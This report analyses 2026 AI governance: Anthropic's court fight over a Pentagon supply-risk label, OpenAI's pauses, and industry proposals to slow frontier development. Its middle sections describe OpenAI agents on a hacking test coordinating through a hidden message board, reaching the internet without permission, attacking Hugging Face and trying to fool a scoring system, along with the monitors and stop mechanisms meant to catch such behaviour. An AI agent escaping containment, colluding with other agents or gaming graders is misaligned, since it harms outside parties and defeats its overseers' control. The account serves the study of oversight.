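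OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or department policy requires human control. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

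### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, and the courts have disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Sided with Anthropic while the case went on |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a separate law on procurement |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, along with the wider bans |
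| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim", referring to the evidence officials offered to justify their actions.

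The Washington majority thought Hegseth's worry was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote about the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, Reuters reports in *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but the military can't base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

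This is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to label the company a security risk, since Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's models are unpredictable too, so this can't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

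On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

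### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It made that claim as a litigant with a reason to emphasise its losses, and the losses did not prevent it from listing on the stock market in November. Even so, holding to this limit did cost it business, whereas it gave up the pause promise before that promise had delayed any model.

The pause promise and the contract prohibition differed in ways that probably mattered. Anyone can check whether a contract contains a prohibition, but Anthropic's own experts could not confidently agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Losing a customer costs money without slowing research, while a long pause would have let rivals pull ahead in the technology. Pausing was also meant to lower the total risk from AI, which depends on what every developer does, whereas people who think surveillance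 is wrong have a reason to refuse to take part in it even if someone else does the work.

Anthropic's refusal may have mattered even though OpenAI readily supplied the Pentagon with an advanced model. Anthropic could not deny the military AI, because the Pentagon had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. But Anthropic had objected to two uses, and nobody outside the government knows whether the military has since put another company's model to either of them. The government also went well beyond switching suppliers and threatened the rest of Anthropic's business, which it would have had little reason to do if the refusal had been pointless.

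On a more favourable reading, Anthropic's refusal changed the terms others obtained. OpenAI's agreement addressed the same two subjects, and OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance while the public was following the dispute. The Pentagon had also just lost a supplier for its classified work, which should have helped OpenAI negotiate. Yet OpenAI says the limits were its own principles, and the Pentagon conceded little by ruling out uses it had already disowned. The published limit on weapons follows existing law and policy, which is much closer to Hegseth's demand than to Anthropic's.

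The evidence therefore supports a modest effect on the wording about surveillance and no demonstrable effect on weapons. Drafts of OpenAI's agreement from before 27 February would help settle the question, but neither side has published them. The designation may also have pushed later agreements the other way by showing other developers that they could be penalised for refusing. Whereas the regulator of American nuclear utilities could close a plant for being too lax, here the government penalised a developer for a limit it considered too strict. If the September ruling stands, companies considering such a limit will have to expect the same.

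## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had delayed any model. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in the second half of 2026. Both pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. The company later published dated accounts of what they saw, so outsiders can follow the warnings inside a frontier developer.

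### What OpenAI staff saw, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests to measure the most a model can do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the open internet. But in mid-May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes on an internal service, and the notes grew into an improvised message board.

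The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What OpenAI staff did | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said | The leaders who ran the response in July |
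| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Advised that nobody had to stop the test | The same leaders, who were still unaware of the board on 5 July |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders to an outage found signs of an intruder with administrator powers | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the known ways in and restarted the tests | The leaders in charge, who did not yet see that agents were working together |
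| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing | The whole company, for another week |
| 16 and 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data | Both companies, which had not yet linked the attack to OpenAI's agents |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests, and told Hugging Face on 20 July | The public, until 21 July |

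OpenAI has not said how the team that saw the first sign in late May interpreted it, or whether anyone on the team reported it. When responders gave their advice on 27 June, they knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate, and they let the test continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling an outage of that service did not know that the message board existed. They treated the outage as a security fault, and the repair happened to erase the board. Agents built a new one about a day after the tests restarted.

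Structural secrecy, which kept Thiokol's objection from NASA's launch officials, fits the events of 5 July well. It explains less about 27 June, when the responders knew the most important fact and judged it tolerable. Their judgment may have been understandable, because ExploitGym asks models to break into software and strange activity during the test could look like the test working as intended.

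OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Security teams look for intruders, and alignment teams look for models that pursue the wrong goals. Here the intruder was a model pursuing the wrong goal, so recognising it required both kinds of expertise. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The need for such rules suggests that people were unsure of these procedures in June.

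OpenAI also had software that could read the agents' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The final response was faster, but on 19 July about five and a half hours still passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the main model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

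### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed to answer, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions.

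The investigators read agents' unredacted reasoning, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit therefore excluded the misbehaviour in training since May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans for repair.

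Because of these limits, the outsiders learned about the agents in detail but almost nothing about the staff. They did not assess why a team took no known action in May, why responders let the test continue in June, or who approved the restart in July. By contrast, after the Boeing door-plug failure, the National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had trained and supervised its workers, and Boeing did not choose the investigators.

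OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

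Even this limited inquiry changed the public account. News reports had said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the scoring system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data. One investigator wrote that the fuller data from the last visit had greatly changed their understanding.

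*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, credits OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objects that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The Decoder reports that METR itself had wanted such investigations to go further, tracing misbehaviour to its causes in training and judging whether a developer's remedies would work, work that could take weeks or months.

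Another criticism, made in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that OpenAI's own report gives essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This is a serious omission, because the report describes the agents' actions to the minute but does not explain the most important human decisions. However, Mowshowitz goes too far in writing that staff who saw the board in late May decided not to halt work or inform their superiors. OpenAI's account establishes such a decision only for 27 June. In May the team may have decided to stay quiet, sent a message that nobody read, or failed to see that there was anything to decide, and each of these would call for a different remedy. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the early signs.

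### Two pauses and a release

OpenAI made three large decisions about its strongest models in the two months after the incident.

| | August pause | Release of GPT-6 Astra | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Stronger evidence of that ability, together with new safeguards | An agent reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline |
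| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | The affected run, then training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | At most five weeks from first warning to launch | Until 1 October, 11 days after the escape |
| Published cost | Delays, and monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing power | No figure | No figure |
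| Condition for going ahead | Stronger security, and more evidence that models behave as intended | Stronger safeguards | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system |

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI had already stopped some other work in July, when it barred its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. OpenAI then let each type of work resume once it met the new security rules. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns before.

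OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. But the announcement describes the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by 18 August, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached that conclusion. OpenAI also listed delays to its training runs among its responses to the incident. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore probably the more important cause, at least at the start.

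The pause was narrow. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules, and OpenAI's products stayed on sale. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while OpenAI did smaller runs to check how the models behaved. The company did not say what result would allow the large run to start, so outsiders could not have judged whether it went ahead too soon.

The new monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pause in the long run. For every 100 units of computing power a monitored model uses, OpenAI uses about 20 more to monitor it. Under the new rules, teams that receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the opposite of what happened at NASA. If the rule had applied on 27 June, responders would have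 had to show that the agents' behaviour was harmless. But managers under pressure could still accept a weak explanation within the 30 minutes.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

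Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some experts thought the July attack already showed Critical ability. The agents had found unknown flaws and used them against another company without human direction. Breaking into one company's systems does not, however, show that a model could break into many. The main model in that attack was an internal prototype, and Astra was not involved. But OpenAI's technical report later disclosed that a model from Astra's family had taken part in the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

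OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out the Critical level. This was more cautious than Anthropic's earlier response to similar uncertainty about biological weapons, when it judged that its models fell short of the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, which calls Astra the first model the company has placed at that level and describes stronger safeguards for its release. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September.

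The release did not in itself break OpenAI's rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring slower development until the right safeguards were ready, so a Critical rating was not a ban. The decision depended on OpenAI's own judgment of whether the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time because its models were approaching the limits. OpenAI may have been learning from experience or making room for a product when it revised the rule in the month it first applied. It said it wanted a broader approach that also covered training, which would be stricter.

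OpenAI has two good arguments for the release. It wants defenders to find weaknesses before attackers do, and it expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Its safeguards also seem to matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. But this result concerns models that misbehave on their own. It is weak evidence about whether a determined criminal could get help from Astra, which is the main danger of selling it.

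The commercial reward was large. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra. No published document shows that the commercial reward influenced the safety decision. OpenAI hasn't published the launch date it had planned before August, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the rating delayed the model.

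### The September pause and the new reviews

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, a structured argument that it was safe to proceed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that the safety case relied on the model having no way to reach the live internet, and on monitors catching it if it found one. OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models. Because the wider pause began later, it may have lasted less than the 11 days between the escape and 1 October.

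Reports differ on why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with agents' behaviour towards government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the separate escape of 20 September. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's mechanism for stopping the model failed. If so, the company had given people clearer authority to stop a run before making sure their order would work.

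The episode shows a practical advantage of a safety case. Because it lists the facts it depends on, staff can tell when one turns out to be false and stop without first proving that a disaster is likely. But a safety case can rest on false assumptions, and this one had allowed the run to begin.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models change too much for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and release to customers. A model now needs a review before moving from one stage to the next. Frontier training takes place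 without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The review before internal use fills a gap. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a review limited to public releases would not have covered it. OpenAI still conducts the reviews itself. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices, but OpenAI did not identify who ordered the pause in its August posts, so they do not show whether the committee used its power to stop anything.

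### Whether competition caused the missed warnings

OpenAI's documents directly support an organisational explanation. They show that knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it, that responders said the test did not have to stop, and that the company's monitors were not watching these tests. None shows anyone ignoring a warning because a rival was close.

Any link between competition and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests is an inference. The company restarted them two days after it found signs of an intruder, which could mean that it was in a hurry to finish or that it sincerely believed the repair had worked. OpenAI never meant to release the main model, so no launch depended directly on its results. But GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests and was on sale by late August. If managers needed its scores by a certain date, production pressure could have influenced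 the restart, but no published evidence shows that they had such a deadline.

Competition more plausibly contributed through its effect on monitoring. A developer with too little computing power to meet demand has a reason not to use a fifth more to monitor its tests. Rivalry makes that computing power more valuable, though a company without rivals would also want to save money. OpenAI gives a different explanation, saying it had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest.

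The hazard externality could have had the same effect without any competition. Suppose OpenAI would lose 1 unit by stopping a test, while an escape would cause losses of 20 units for OpenAI and 180 for other people. OpenAI should stop the test when the chance of an escape is above 5% if it counts only its own losses, or above 0.5% if it counts everyone's. A responder who put the chance at 2% would therefore stop the test if they counted everyone's losses, but let it continue if they counted only OpenAI's. In July the attack affected Hugging Face's data and systems, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

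The contrast between May and September is the best evidence that rivalry alone does not explain OpenAI's decisions. In both months, staff learned that an agent had reached the internet without permission. No halt is known to have followed in May, but in September OpenAI stopped one run and then most work on its strongest models. OpenAI still faced competition in September, but it took the sign more seriously and had changed who had the authority to act on it. However, the attack had also made it much more embarrassing to carry on, so competition may have mattered in both months and been outweighed in September.

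Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. These disclosures do not establish whether competition played a part, because the companies share both a market and similar technology. The messages of the team that saw the board in May, the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June, and any release schedule that depended on the tests would be more useful.

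### Whether a leading company can stop alone

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work without a court order or an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic, its closest competitor, did not join the August pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had publicly argued days earlier, citing a 186-page risk report, that it did not need to pause while its own safeguards held.

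The two pauses were short, though, lasting at most 25 days in total. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimated in September, about 14 points a year on its index, a complete standstill of that length would set a developer back about one point. OpenAI's models were still level with the best in October and November. But those scores are an incomplete measure of how far the pauses set the company back, because Astra was on sale before the second pause began and the delay to the largest training run might affect only later models.

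OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, and even a company with no concern for outsiders would want that control back. A long pause over a danger that would fall mostly on other people would be a harder test of unilateral restraint. OpenAI faced something closer to that test when it decided whether to release Astra, and it chose to add safeguards and sell the model.

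Staff had evidence of forbidden internet access in May, but OpenAI paused its newest models only after another company had announced a break-in. The September pause is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on a failure in its own controls before anyone reported serious harm from it. But it was under close public attention at the time, and nobody can yet tell whether it would react the same way after a few quiet years.

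OpenAI does not present its pauses as a substitute for rules that bind everyone. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other developers but that rivals might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui. By the end of November, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company was describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage and asking other developers to accept common limits.

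## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

Anthropic asked for common limits eleven weeks before OpenAI did, and the heads of several rival companies welcomed the idea. By December 2026 they still disagreed about what to limit, who should check compliance, and whether a government should be able to stop a company that broke the rules.

### How rivals came to call for a slower pace

In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, proposed that developers and governments create a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI together. They warned that models might soon design their own successors without human help, which they called full recursive self-improvement, Quartz reported. Anthropic loosely modeled the proposal on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns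 AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, doubted that Anthropic meant it, saying of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead."

Two more appeals came in July, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. It would resemble the institute that American nuclear utilities founded after Three Mile Island, except that its members would compete for customers. The other appeal came from 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts it among the forerunners of OpenAI's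 own proposal.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI business, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dissented, and Parekh writes that Washington then called the idea a hoax. Agreeing was easy for the executives at that stage because none of them had to slow anything down. But each had now publicly welcomed restraint by the others, which makes it harder for them to claim later that rivals left them no choice.

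### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it made little sense then because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could not learn much from them about controlling models that can. Amodei thinks current models are capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

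Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims and greater ability could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for that forecast. He points out that other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but milder incidents, and argues that every developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

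The argument that the time can be used well matters more than the forecast. In Gan's model, delay lowers the danger only if safety research makes later models safer. The plan therefore depends on Amodei's claim that researchers learn a great deal from today's models.

The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Evaluators with employee-like access check whether each developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
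- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense does not mean halting training. Amodei still calls a full pause both infeasible and undesirable.

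### The race to the top

Amodei had long defended a different remedy for competition, a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is viable and market pressure makes the others copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

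Competition for researchers could plausibly improve safety for the same reason that competition improved English hospitals after 2006. AI researchers can judge a developer's safety work better than most customers can, many of them care about it, and they are scarce enough to choose between employers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, which gives the idea some support. But the claim that hiring pressure drove them comes from Amodei, Anthropic's own chief executive, and it covers practices that a company can copy without falling behind. Researchers who prefer an employer with good safeguards may still not want to join one whose models are a year out of date.

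Amodei accepts that leading the field creates a conflict, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy of leading by example. But his call for pacing amounts to an admission that example alone will not control the speed of development, because a company that slows down to set an example loses the lead that made its example influential.

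### An outline for a law

The November essay moved from general steps to an outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

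The two remaining parts deal with the speed of development. One is a waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The other would block a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down.

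Under this outline, an agency could stop an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train" and notes that it received little attention. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not think compliance should protect companies from lawsuits.

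Anthropic paired the outline with steps of its own, which Amodei describes as experiments rather than permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial". More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. The company also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

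Some reports confused two separate decisions by Anthropic: a six-week delay to pretraining, and a pause in general releases until the company has better filters against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and Parekh both make clear that the delay applies to pretraining. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and that he may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

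Six weeks is substantial compared with the gap between the top three developers, which was three points on Epoch AI's index in October. At the rate Epoch AI estimated in September, the best models gain about 1.6 points in six weeks, more than half of that gap. But six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

The 14-day wait is weaker than the periods proposed for the law. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now has the car slowing only to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from critical capability. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84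 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the law's proposed periods. The true delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Staff may use a new model for safety research from the first day, though such research can reveal ways to make models more capable. Still, the rule is meant to help testers find serious faults before a model influences its successor, and two weeks gives them a better chance of doing so than the 24 hours for which the company held a model back from internal use in February.

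### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

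They did suggest a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing between, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, measured before reinforcement learning begins.

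Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, even though they help competitors judge the company's progress. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures and argued against relying on loss as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

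Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
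| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, but the more capable o3 would not have. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could also cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, which would let them avoid the limit with almost no drawback. Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

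OpenAI's data support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Loss figures also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and which text it uses. Kaplan notes that the two companies' curves can be compared only in shape, not in height. A common limit would therefore require an outside body to test every model on the same unpublished text.

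A loss limit could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models held at the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading developers, a limit would reduce the yearly gain on the Epoch index from about 14 points to about 7. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and treats a halving as the most a limit could achieve, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't restrict.

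Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so Kaplan's figures are evidence against relying on loss alone, not against the whole proposal. Kaplan wants to add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would verify the numbers. The two companies are closer on measurement than on enforcement. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI has not named any role for government.

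### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these plans that has been signed. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Gan describes four layers of protection that each company agreed to. Each will set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will examine them, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

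The Accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties, no limit on the speed of development and no duty to publish what auditors find, though it says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. The companies still have to agree on standards at their meetings, so auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Each company also hires its own auditor, so auditors may lose business if they report problems, as New York garages lost customers by failing their cars.

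| | Amodei's outline for a law | Altman and Brockman's limits | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would restrain | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, and the use of new models to build the next | How far AI may exceed human ability | No limit on capability or speed |
| Who checks | A government agency or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not specified | An auditor hired by the company, and a board committee |
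| If a company fails | The agency can block training or release | Not specified | No penalty |

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because audits do not change the number of rivals, the value of the prize or the advantage of a head start. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed.

Audits can make racing less dangerous, but companies would offset part of the improvement by racing faster. If audits made safety research 50% more productive and companies kept their speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main example would fall from 75% to about 51%. But when each step forward is safer, a racing company has less reason to hold back. Companies would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 78%, and the probability would fall only to 59%, losing about a third of the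 reduction.

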